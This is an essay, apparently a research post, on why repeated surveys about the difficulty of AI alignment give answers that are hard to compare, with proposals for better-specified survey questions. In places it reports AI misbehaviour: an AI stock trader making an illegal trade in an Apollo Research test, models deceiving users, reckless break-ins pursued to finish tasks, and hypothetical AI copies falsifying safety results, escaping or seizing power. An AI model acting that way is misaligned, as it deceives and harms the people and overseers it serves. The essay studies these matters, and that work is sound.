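People tend to picture AI that is somewhat ahead of the AI they know. AI Impacts asked researchers about "highly advanced AI" in 2016, when a program that could beat a Go champion was new, and again in 2023, when chatbots were widely available. A system that seemed highly advanced to respondents in 2016 may have seemed ordinary to those in 2023.

The kind of AI can change as well as its ability. According to Transformer, three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. At the time, people expected powerful AI to come from systems that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and it wasn't clear how to teach those systems what people care about. Language models start by learning from huge amounts of human writing, which is full of human values. A researcher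 who answered "very hard" in 2019 and "fairly hard" in 2026 may have been thinking of a different kind of AI each time, without changing their view of either.

The risk threshold can also change. People may become stricter after an accident, or more lenient once they are used to a risk. They may demand more of AI as they trust it with more important work. Boaz Barak argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that alignment isn't keeping up with the stakes. Someone who agrees could accept that every new model behaves better than the last and still report each year that alignment is further from good enough.

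Even the labels on a scale can change meaning. The second-hardest mark on Chris Olah's chart is P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that half the terms in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent, but they don't settle P versus NP itself.

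Suppose that in 2024 a researcher, Dana, chose "P versus NP" on Olah's chart because she expected alignment to remain unsolved for decades. In December 2026 she still expects this, but she now thinks AI might settle P versus NP within a year or two. The label no longer expresses her view, so she moves her answer towards "impossible". A survey would record this as growing pessimism about alignment, although only her forecast for P versus NP has changed. Another researcher, who took the label to mean a problem that money alone can't solve, might keep the same answer.

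AI has sped up the search for proofs much more than the building of rockets, so the label "Apollo" may now suggest a longer project than "P versus NP" does.

AI's ability to solve problems of this sort also doesn't show that it will soon solve alignment. A computer can check the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann proof, but it can't check a claim that a superintelligence is aligned.

### Progress that looks like a setback

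The invented formula for alignment effort shows how repeating a question can mislead. Suppose a survey asks how many researcher-years alignment will take. Respondents picture an AI about as good as a skilled programmer, in limited use and with a 10% acceptable risk, so they answer 1,000. New techniques then halve the effort at every capability level. But by the next survey AI has advanced, and respondents picture an AI that programs far better than any person and takes ten times as much work to align. They answer 1,000 × ½ × 10 = 5,000.

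| System | Effort before the new techniques | Effort after |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level programmer | **1,000** | 500 |
| Superhuman programmer | 10,000 | **5,000** |

The survey records only the two figures in bold. Alignment has become half as hard for each system, but the reported difficulty has risen fivefold. The reported figure would have stayed at 1,000 only if the new techniques had cut the effort tenfold.

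A stricter threshold can completely hide the same progress. If respondents still picture the human-level programmer but now accept only a 1% risk, the effort doubles under the formula. This cancels the benefit of the new techniques, so they answer 1,000 both times and alignment research seems to have made no progress.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose respondents first picture the superhuman programmer and answer 10,000 researcher-years. After a few years of working with helpful AI assistants, they picture those when they hear "AI" and answer 1,000. Nobody has discovered any new techniques, and the superhuman programmer would still take 10,000 researcher-years to align. This mistake is probably the more dangerous one, because it could lead people to stop preparing for future systems.

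*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* notes this temptation. It describes its author's trust in current models as remarkably high, but attributes most of it to the models' lack of ability, since they couldn't seize power if they tried. One reader has to keep reminding themselves that most of the risk comes from much more powerful systems that could arrive a few years later.

The author sees one good reason for more optimism. The first AI systems to transform the economy may be, in many ways, "really dumb". If so, systems too weak to be very dangerous could help a lot with alignment research. People would then have to align these weaker systems first, though superintelligence would be no easier to align without their help. The author therefore concludes that automated alignment research looks viable, but not that alignment will solve itself.

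### Telling the cases apart

The simplest check is to repeat a question that specifies the system, its use and the acceptable risk. If the survey had asked both times about a human-level programmer in limited use with a 10% risk, the answers would have fallen from 1,000 to 500. But this works only if the original question was precise.

If the original question was vague, researchers can repeat it word for word and then ask people what they had in mind. Asking afterwards keeps the follow-up from influencing the answer. The follow-up should be about particulars, such as whether the system could run a company or whether anybody would check its work. Asking only whether the question was clear won't help much. People in Conrad and Schober's telephone survey hardly ever noticed that they had misunderstood a question.

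Researchers can also ask the same people to rate the earlier problem again. In the example, they would ask, "Knowing what you know now, how much work did the system you pictured last time need?" and people would answer 500. Their original answer was 1,000, so they now think that problem is half as hard as they did then. Their new answer of 5,000 is higher because they are now picturing a problem ten times as hard.

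People may misremember their earlier views or adjust them to seem consistent or wise, so this method works best if they wrote down what they were picturing the first time. Asking the same people also rules out the simpler explanation that the second survey reached people with different opinions.

| What has changed | Answer to the old, precise question | What people say they picture | New rating of the earlier problem |
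|---|---|---|---|
| Their view of the problem | Different | Same system and risk | Different |
| The system they picture | Same | Different system | Same |
| Their risk threshold | Same | Different acceptable risk | Same |
| The meaning of a label | Same in researcher-years | Same system and risk | Same in researcher-years, but perhaps a different label |

Several of these can happen at once, as they did in the fivefold example. It helps if people break their view into separate claims. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* goes through a list of reasons not to worry about AI, giving each a new probability after a year and noting whether it had changed. The claims that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence and that it won't be a physical threat both stayed at 1%, so neither accounts for any change in the author's overall estimate.

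### Why David Dalrymple became more optimistic

Two people who worked on AI safety have publicly become much more optimistic. One of them, David Dalrymple, was running a British government programme on AI safety in January 2026 when he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

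Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, explained his reasons that month in *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour. From about 2016 to 2023 he had reasoned largely from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, which showed that an AI could gain strategic skill without acquiring any morals. He now thinks the most efficient way to make an AI capable is to have it learn nearly all human concepts and improve on them. He also thinks the best language models have grasped what it means to be good. For these reasons, he considers alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

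To some extent, he has only replaced one picture with another. In a second dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he tells an interviewer called Vals that it would be almost impossibly hard to design rewards that made an AI good if it learned from scratch as AlphaZero did. He would apparently still call aligning that kind of system "extremely" hard. But he has changed his view of which kind of AI companies will build and how that kind will turn out. Both are beliefs about the world, and both ought to affect an estimate of whether AI will kill everyone.

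He is also thinking of future models. In the dialogue with Vals, he says that AI development on its present course, including AI that improves itself, will probably lead to systems that can bring the dangerous period to an acceptable end. So he does seem to have changed his answer to the fairly well-defined question of whether superintelligence developed from language models would kill everyone. A more lenient threshold for acceptable risk can't explain the change, since he was estimating a probability and still calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

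It is less clear how much of the update concerns whether AI does what developers and users intend. Dalrymple uses "alignment" to mean making an AI behave as a good agent, which would sometimes require it to refuse its user. He also thinks it would be a mistake for people to keep control of most of the future. Someone who wants AI to remain under human control could accept his whole argument and be alarmed by it.

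The condition that alignment makes no further progress is also ambiguous. If his earlier estimate allowed for future research and the new one doesn't, his optimism has grown by more than the difference between the two estimates. But he expects self-improving AI to become morally better as it improves, and some people would call that progress on alignment.

By mid-2026 his estimate was below 5%, he says in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The remaining risk includes the chance that he is wrong about AI becoming wise, biological attacks, and a military first strike with an unproven weapon. His figure covers more than misalignment, because people could cause either of the last two with an AI that does exactly what they ask.

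It also leaves out biological humans' gradual loss of power, which other surveys can count. Dalrymple thinks this loss is "100% inevitable" over the next century, but not necessarily bad. If AI Impacts asked him about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", he could answer less than 5% or nearly 100%, depending on whether he thought the loss was severe enough to count. He has expected this loss for as long as he can remember, so it doesn't explain why his estimate fell.

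His evidence comes mostly from talking to models. Since GPT-2, he has tested new language models to see whether they are becoming wise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that they weren't until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4, which seemed to be moving in the right direction. He thought Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps backwards, but that Fable 5 was back on track. He is asking nearly the same question about a named system each time, and his criticism of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggests that he isn't simply approving of whatever is newest.

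But Dalrymple's judgment may have changed along with the models. Vendrov points out that Dalrymple seems to have been convinced mostly by thousands of hours of talking to language models. Either he is right and the technical problem of alignment is basically solved, or the models have fooled someone who understands the dangers unusually well. One reader's less sinister explanation is that people who spend a lot of time with something come to love it and judge it too kindly. Dalrymple himself recommends that some people avoid talking to the models as a precaution, and says he can't pass his evidence on to others.

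He could test this by rating old and new models' answers again without knowing which model wrote them. If he now found wisdom in GPT-4 answers he had once dismissed, his standard would have changed. If he still rejected them and preferred the newer ones, it would be more likely that the models had changed, though they might only have become better at sounding wise. Alfour objects that the models regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agrees that they often deceive users, but compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam. Another reader of Vendrov's post asks how anyone could know that this understanding would survive a major change in how developers build AI. His comments on AlphaZero suggest that it might not if developers no longer began by training AI on human writing.

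### Why Adrià Garriga-Alonso left alignment work

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He explains this view in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*. He gives no earlier estimate to compare it with. He claims only that AI will do what its developers intend, and says he is fairly but not fully convinced of this.

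The traditional worry is that if developers train an AI hard enough on an imperfect measure of success, it will come to value things nobody wanted. Garriga-Alonso observes that developers have greatly increased this kind of training and their models have only become better at following their intent. In a test he discusses, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, an AI stock trader under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade. He thinks the AI had inferred that the managers wanted it to. Such behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and happened nearly every time when they strongly encouraged it. In an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, training a model against a lie detector reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

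All of this concerns existing models, and Garriga-Alonso expects the objection that these are too weak to attempt a takeover. He replies that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen them plan one. He expects each aligned model to help developers align the next. So the question that has stayed the same is whether today's methods will keep working as models improve, and he now answers "probably".

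His conclusion therefore depends on how well the evidence carries over to more capable models. Jan Leike has also become more optimistic about present models but considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, so the two could agree about this year's AI but disagree about later systems. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* points to Hubinger's worry that training on long tasks could give an AI dangerous goals. A model without such goals yet would have nothing to hide, so its honest reasoning wouldn't show that its successors will be safe.

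The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are mixed evidence. The models ignored signs that their targets were real, but they were recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks, not plotting to take over.

Garriga-Alonso's resignation is weaker evidence about difficulty than his arguments. People can leave a field because they think its problem is easy or because they think enough others are working on it. He told Evan Hubinger that current levels of investment seem to be working, and that "we'd be in terrible shape" if everyone quit. So he may think that alignment still takes a great deal of work, but that enough people are already doing it.

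## How can the question be written so that answers are comparable?

A survey writer can make answers about alignment comparable by specifying six details in the question. The table lists them, with examples of wording that is too vague.

| Detail | What to specify | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| System | The tasks it can do, or a measured ability | "Advanced AI" |
| Work | What people want from it | "Beneficial uses" |
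| Setting | Its access, the number of copies and which actions need approval | "Deployed" |
| Harm | An event that an outsider could recognise | "Goes badly" |
| Accepted risk | The highest acceptable chance of that harm, over a stated period | "Safe enough" |
| Effort and care | How long researchers have, and how carefully people apply their methods | "Reasonable precautions" |

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview project, handles the first detail well by defining human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. The word "cognitive" makes clear that the system doesn't need to do physical work, and "roughly 100%" excludes a system that can prove theorems but can't plan an experiment.

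With the details filled in, "How hard is alignment?" becomes several questions. One concerns a human-level AI researcher inside a company:

> A company has an AI system that can carry out month-long machine learning projects about as well as a professional researcher. It runs 1,000 copies to do alignment research on its next model. The copies have no internet access, and staff review their conclusions before acting on them. The company uses the best safety methods it knows and doesn't skip steps to save time. Researchers have three years to prepare. How many researcher-years of safety research would it take to reduce to 1 in 1,000 the chance that the copies deliberately falsify a safety result or escape from the company's computers within their first year of work?

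Another concerns widely deployed superintelligence:

> AI systems outperform the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task, including science, engineering and military strategy. Hundreds of companies and governments use millions of copies to run businesses, laboratories and public services. The systems have internet access and take most actions without human approval. The leading developers share their safety methods and apply them carefully, but some smaller ones skip steps. Researchers have ten years to prepare. A catastrophe means that, within ten years of wide deployment, AI systems kill a billion people or permanently take power from human governments, against the intentions of the people running the systems. How many researcher-years of safety research would it take to reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 10 in 1,000?

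The numbers are only examples, and respondents can estimate how much work it would take to reach a 1-in-1,000 risk without finding that risk acceptable. The choice of harm matters just as much. The first question counts only deliberate sabotage, so someone could give a low answer and still be very worried that AI researchers will make honest but disastrous mistakes.

The survey could ask how much work would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being enough, since a single figure wouldn't show how unsure people are. It could also let people answer "none" or "no amount".

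Some people already separate the two problems. One commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* did not object to improving the instructions developers give today's models, but thought this work on "current alignment" had little to do with "endgame alignment".

Both questions express the risk per 1,000 because *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies like these may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%. But it warns against comparing frequencies with different denominators, such as "1 in 500" and "1 in 700", because some readers think the bigger number means a higher chance.

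### Risk estimates and risk thresholds

A survey can also ask people how high they think the risk is and how high a risk they would accept, as the Institute for Security and Technology did. These should be separate questions, because the first answer is an estimate and the second depends partly on values. A report on expert judgment published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists estimates and value judgments as different kinds of judgment.

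Suppose two people answer "no" when a survey asks whether AI will be safe enough. One puts the risk at 0.1% but would accept only 0.01%, while the other puts it at 20% and would accept 5%. If both learned that the risk was really 1%, the first would still answer "no" but the second would switch to "yes", which nobody could predict from their original answers.

An estimate can also mislead without a threshold. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and put it at about 15%. Anyone who saw only the number would probably think she was a pessimist.

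The two questions should use the same format. In the study of college graduates by Karger's team, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when participants saw the odds of other unlikely events and had to answer in the form "1 in X". When the researchers later removed the most unlikely examples from the list, they found that several people were choosing the lowest number on offer. Karger isn't sure whether these people misjudge small probabilities or just want to say that the risk is very low.

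Examples of known risks can also help people estimate small probabilities. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a true figure, so the safest course is to show everyone the same examples. If a survey asked for the estimate as a percentage and the threshold as "1 in X", the format alone could produce the gap between them.

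### Three survey designs

The simplest design is one fully specified question. It suits a company or government with a particular decision to make, and researchers can easily repeat it a few years later. But it covers only one case, and people who agree on how hard it is to align an AI that does research on a closed network might disagree completely about superintelligence.

A small grid of questions covers more cases by changing one choice at a time:

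| Version | System | Setting | Accepted yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-level AI researcher | Closed network, staff review | 10 in 1,000 |
| More capable | Superhuman AI researcher | Closed network, staff review | 10 in 1,000 |
| More freedom | Human-level AI researcher | Internet access, no review | 10 in 1,000 |
| Stricter | Human-level AI researcher | Closed network, staff review | 1 in 1,000 |
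| All three | Superhuman AI researcher | Internet access, no review | 1 in 1,000 |

The last version is included because the choices can multiply each other's effects. Without it, a survey of people who think like Anna and Ben would miss most of the difference between the easiest and hardest cases.

It is better to have each person answer one of the five versions, chosen at random, before they see and answer the other four. Researchers can then compare the first answers between groups and use the later ones to see how individuals respond to each change. The first answers are needed because people who have seen several versions may adjust one answer to fit another. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on cancer of the oesophagus marked several probabilities on a single line and seemed to space the marks to look neat.

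The third design is to ask an open question and then "What did you have in mind?" This can uncover assumptions that the survey writer never thought of. *Big Picture AI Safety* used open questions to explore ideas too vague or intuitive for earlier surveys. It asked people what they expected the first human-level AI to look like, as well as when it might arrive. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* similarly asks people who make this claim, which its author often hears, to explain each term.

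However, researchers can't sensibly average answers to an open question, because each person may have interpreted it differently. People may also invent a clear picture afterwards that they didn't have at the time. The open question is therefore most useful in a small trial to find which details people fill in differently, so that the grid can vary those details.

### How much do the details explain?

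Random assignment also lets researchers measure how much the details matter. Suppose they give two versions of a question, answered on a scale from 0 to 100, to two groups of equal size. If the groups are large, they should hold about the same range of beliefs, so a big gap between their average answers probably comes from the versions. The spread of all the answers has two parts:

total variance = average variance within versions + variance between version means

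Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the groups average 20 and 60, the overall mean is 40, and each group's mean is 20 away from it. The variance between versions is therefore 20² = 400. If the standard deviation within each group is 10, the variance within versions is 10² = 100. The total is 500, so the version explains 400/500, or 80%, of the variance.

With small groups, chance can look like an effect. If each group has only five people, the version will seem to explain about 11% of the variance on average, even if it makes no difference. With 50 in each group, this falls to about 1%.

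The percentage also depends on which versions the researchers choose, and comparing a spell-checker with a superintelligence could make it very high. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement over the original, vague question comes from people reading it differently. Researchers could measure that by giving the vague question to a third random group. If the variance in that group were 500, compared with 100 within each precise version, most of the group's disagreement would probably come from different readings. A variance of about 100 would suggest that people probably read the question in much the same way.

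The survey also needs a control, because people's answers change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. AI Impacts got forecasts of both 17 and 34 years for the same event by wording the question in two ways. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports AI Impacts' first survey, found this effect in all its forecasting questions and averaged the answers to the two wordings. Averaging is reasonable for a forecast, but someone measuring the effect of the deployment setting needs to know how large the wording effect is. They could write two versions that give the same six details in different words. If the answers to those versions differ as much as the answers to two versions with different settings, the survey is no evidence that the setting matters.

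If answers are given in researcher-years, a few enormous ones can also dominate the average. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that errors in expert forecasts include so many extreme values that their averages may never stabilize, even in large samples.

Logarithms help keep very large answers from dominating the comparison. Suppose three people answer 100, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years to one version of the question, and three others answer 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million to another. The second group's answers are a hundred times larger, but the version explains only 25% of the variance because the answer of 1 million dominates the calculation. In base-10 logarithms, the answers are 2, 3 and 4 in the first group and 4, 5 and 6 in the second, and the version explains 60%. Researchers would need to report answers of "none" and "no amount" separately,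 because neither has a usable logarithm.

### Clarity and accessibility

Longer questions may put people off. Staff at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, organised some 2026 polls and discussed this problem with their readers.

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers how far they agreed with statements such as "Benchmarks will become useless due to eval awareness". Eval awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. The paper explained some of the terms in footnotes and asked readers to assume a period of roughly two years unless a statement specified otherwise.

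One reader, Vasco Grilo, wanted to take part but didn't know how to answer. He asked whether the statement about benchmarks meant 90% of them or 99.9%, whether it covered present or future benchmarks, and how useless they had to become. He wrote that his answers "could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions". He recommended making each question clear enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site, although he accepted that fewer people would then take part. Jonah Woodward, one of the organisers, replied that there might be a trade-off between clarity and accessibility. One voter changed an answer "quite a lot" after learning from a comment that they had misunderstood the question.

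Grilo is right about the problem, but his standard is higher than a survey on alignment difficulty needs. A forecasting site must eventually decide who was right, so it has to plan for every borderline case, whereas a survey only needs respondents to picture roughly the same thing.

Woodward is right that making the question clear adds work, but the survey can divide that work among respondents. Grace and colleagues wanted forecasts for 39 tasks, so they asked each person about only four and still got around 250 forecasts per task. Similarly, each person could answer one version from the grid. This requires a fairly large survey, since 100 respondents would mean only 20 for each of the five versions. CaML received 1,444 votes on 15 polls, or about 96 per poll, which would be enough for two versions of each poll.

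CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares these votes with the answers of a panel of 14 researchers (15 in one version of the announcement). For example, 84% of the community agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, but the panel was almost evenly split. The two groups didn't see the same text, because CaML added clarifications to the polls after hearing from the panel. The panel was also unusual, because most of its members focus on *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. The difference could therefore come from the wording, the choice of people or a real difference in expertise.

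CaML also asked whether the AI safety community neglects the suffering of non-humans, and the community's answers varied more on this than on any other statement. CaML thinks people who agreed were more likely to mean that it gets too little attention relative to its moral importance, while those who disagreed meant that it gets plenty compared with what most people would give it. "Neglected", like "hard", needs a point of comparison. Everyone in the community saw the same version of the statement, so CaML can't tell how much of the disagreement came from people reading "neglected" differently.

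### Other objections

A precise question can have a very uncertain answer. Some people object that precise questions create false precision, because nobody knows whether aligning superintelligence would take 10,000 researcher-years or 10 million, but someone who answers with that range has expressed their uncertainty clearly. An answer in words would often hide it. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock finds that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

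Some respondents may also think a question's conditions make no sense. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked in its first set of polls whether "partially aligned" AIs would keep their values after reflecting on them. One voter, Max Clarke, thought "partially aligned" had no meaning there and voted 100% disagree. An organiser replied that this was the right vote for someone with that view. Anyone reading the totals would mistake his objection to the question for a confident forecast. CaML's scale also had the same middle option for unsure and neutral respondents. Someone might similarly reject a condition about how companies use superintelligence, because they think companies could no longer choose how to use it once it existed. The survey should let such people answer "This couldn't happen" and explain why, and should report how many choose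 that answer. If a third do, the survey needs a different question.

Other assumptions are harder to notice. The first polls included the statement that "robust alignment" requires some work on alignment during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, called this "the wrong question" because he doesn't expect any current approach to work. Jasmine Brazilek explained that people should disagree with the statement if they thought either that later training was enough or that alignment needed a completely new paradigm. An extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist would therefore give the same answer. Separate options for the two views would have solved this. The organisers had also left "robust alignment" vague on purpose so people could apply their own idea of how hard alignment is. As a result, two voters could disagree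 about pretraining only because they have different standards for "robust".

Even the two rewritten questions assume that safety research reduces the risk, although some people think it mainly helps companies build more dangerous systems. A trial with people from opposing camps would probably reveal problems like this, if the survey writer invited them to criticise the questions as well as answer them.

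Changing a survey question makes its answers harder to compare with those from older surveys. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk on the danger of superintelligence. They adapted AI Impacts' 2023 question about human extinction or disempowerment, but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also replaced open-ended answers with seven ranges. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The higher figure may be due to the new assumption, two more years of AI progress, or the kind of person who goes to such a talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge all of these possibilities but can't separate their effects.

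Researchers can avoid much of this by asking the old and new questions side by side, each to a random half of the sample. Suppose the average answer to the old question was 10% in the last survey and is 13% in this one, while the average answer to the new question is 20%. Answers to the old question have risen 3 points, and the new wording accounts for the 7-point gap between the halves. The 3-point rise could still have happened without any real change in opinion, if people now picture a different kind of AI.

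Old questions can be valuable even when they are vague. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers expected most of those tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. But researchers may also have understood "every task" differently after a year of using ChatGPT.

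*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the move to 2047 reflects real progress or just a long-standing habit of expecting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. It describes a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly, which may help distinguish genuine changes of mind from noise.
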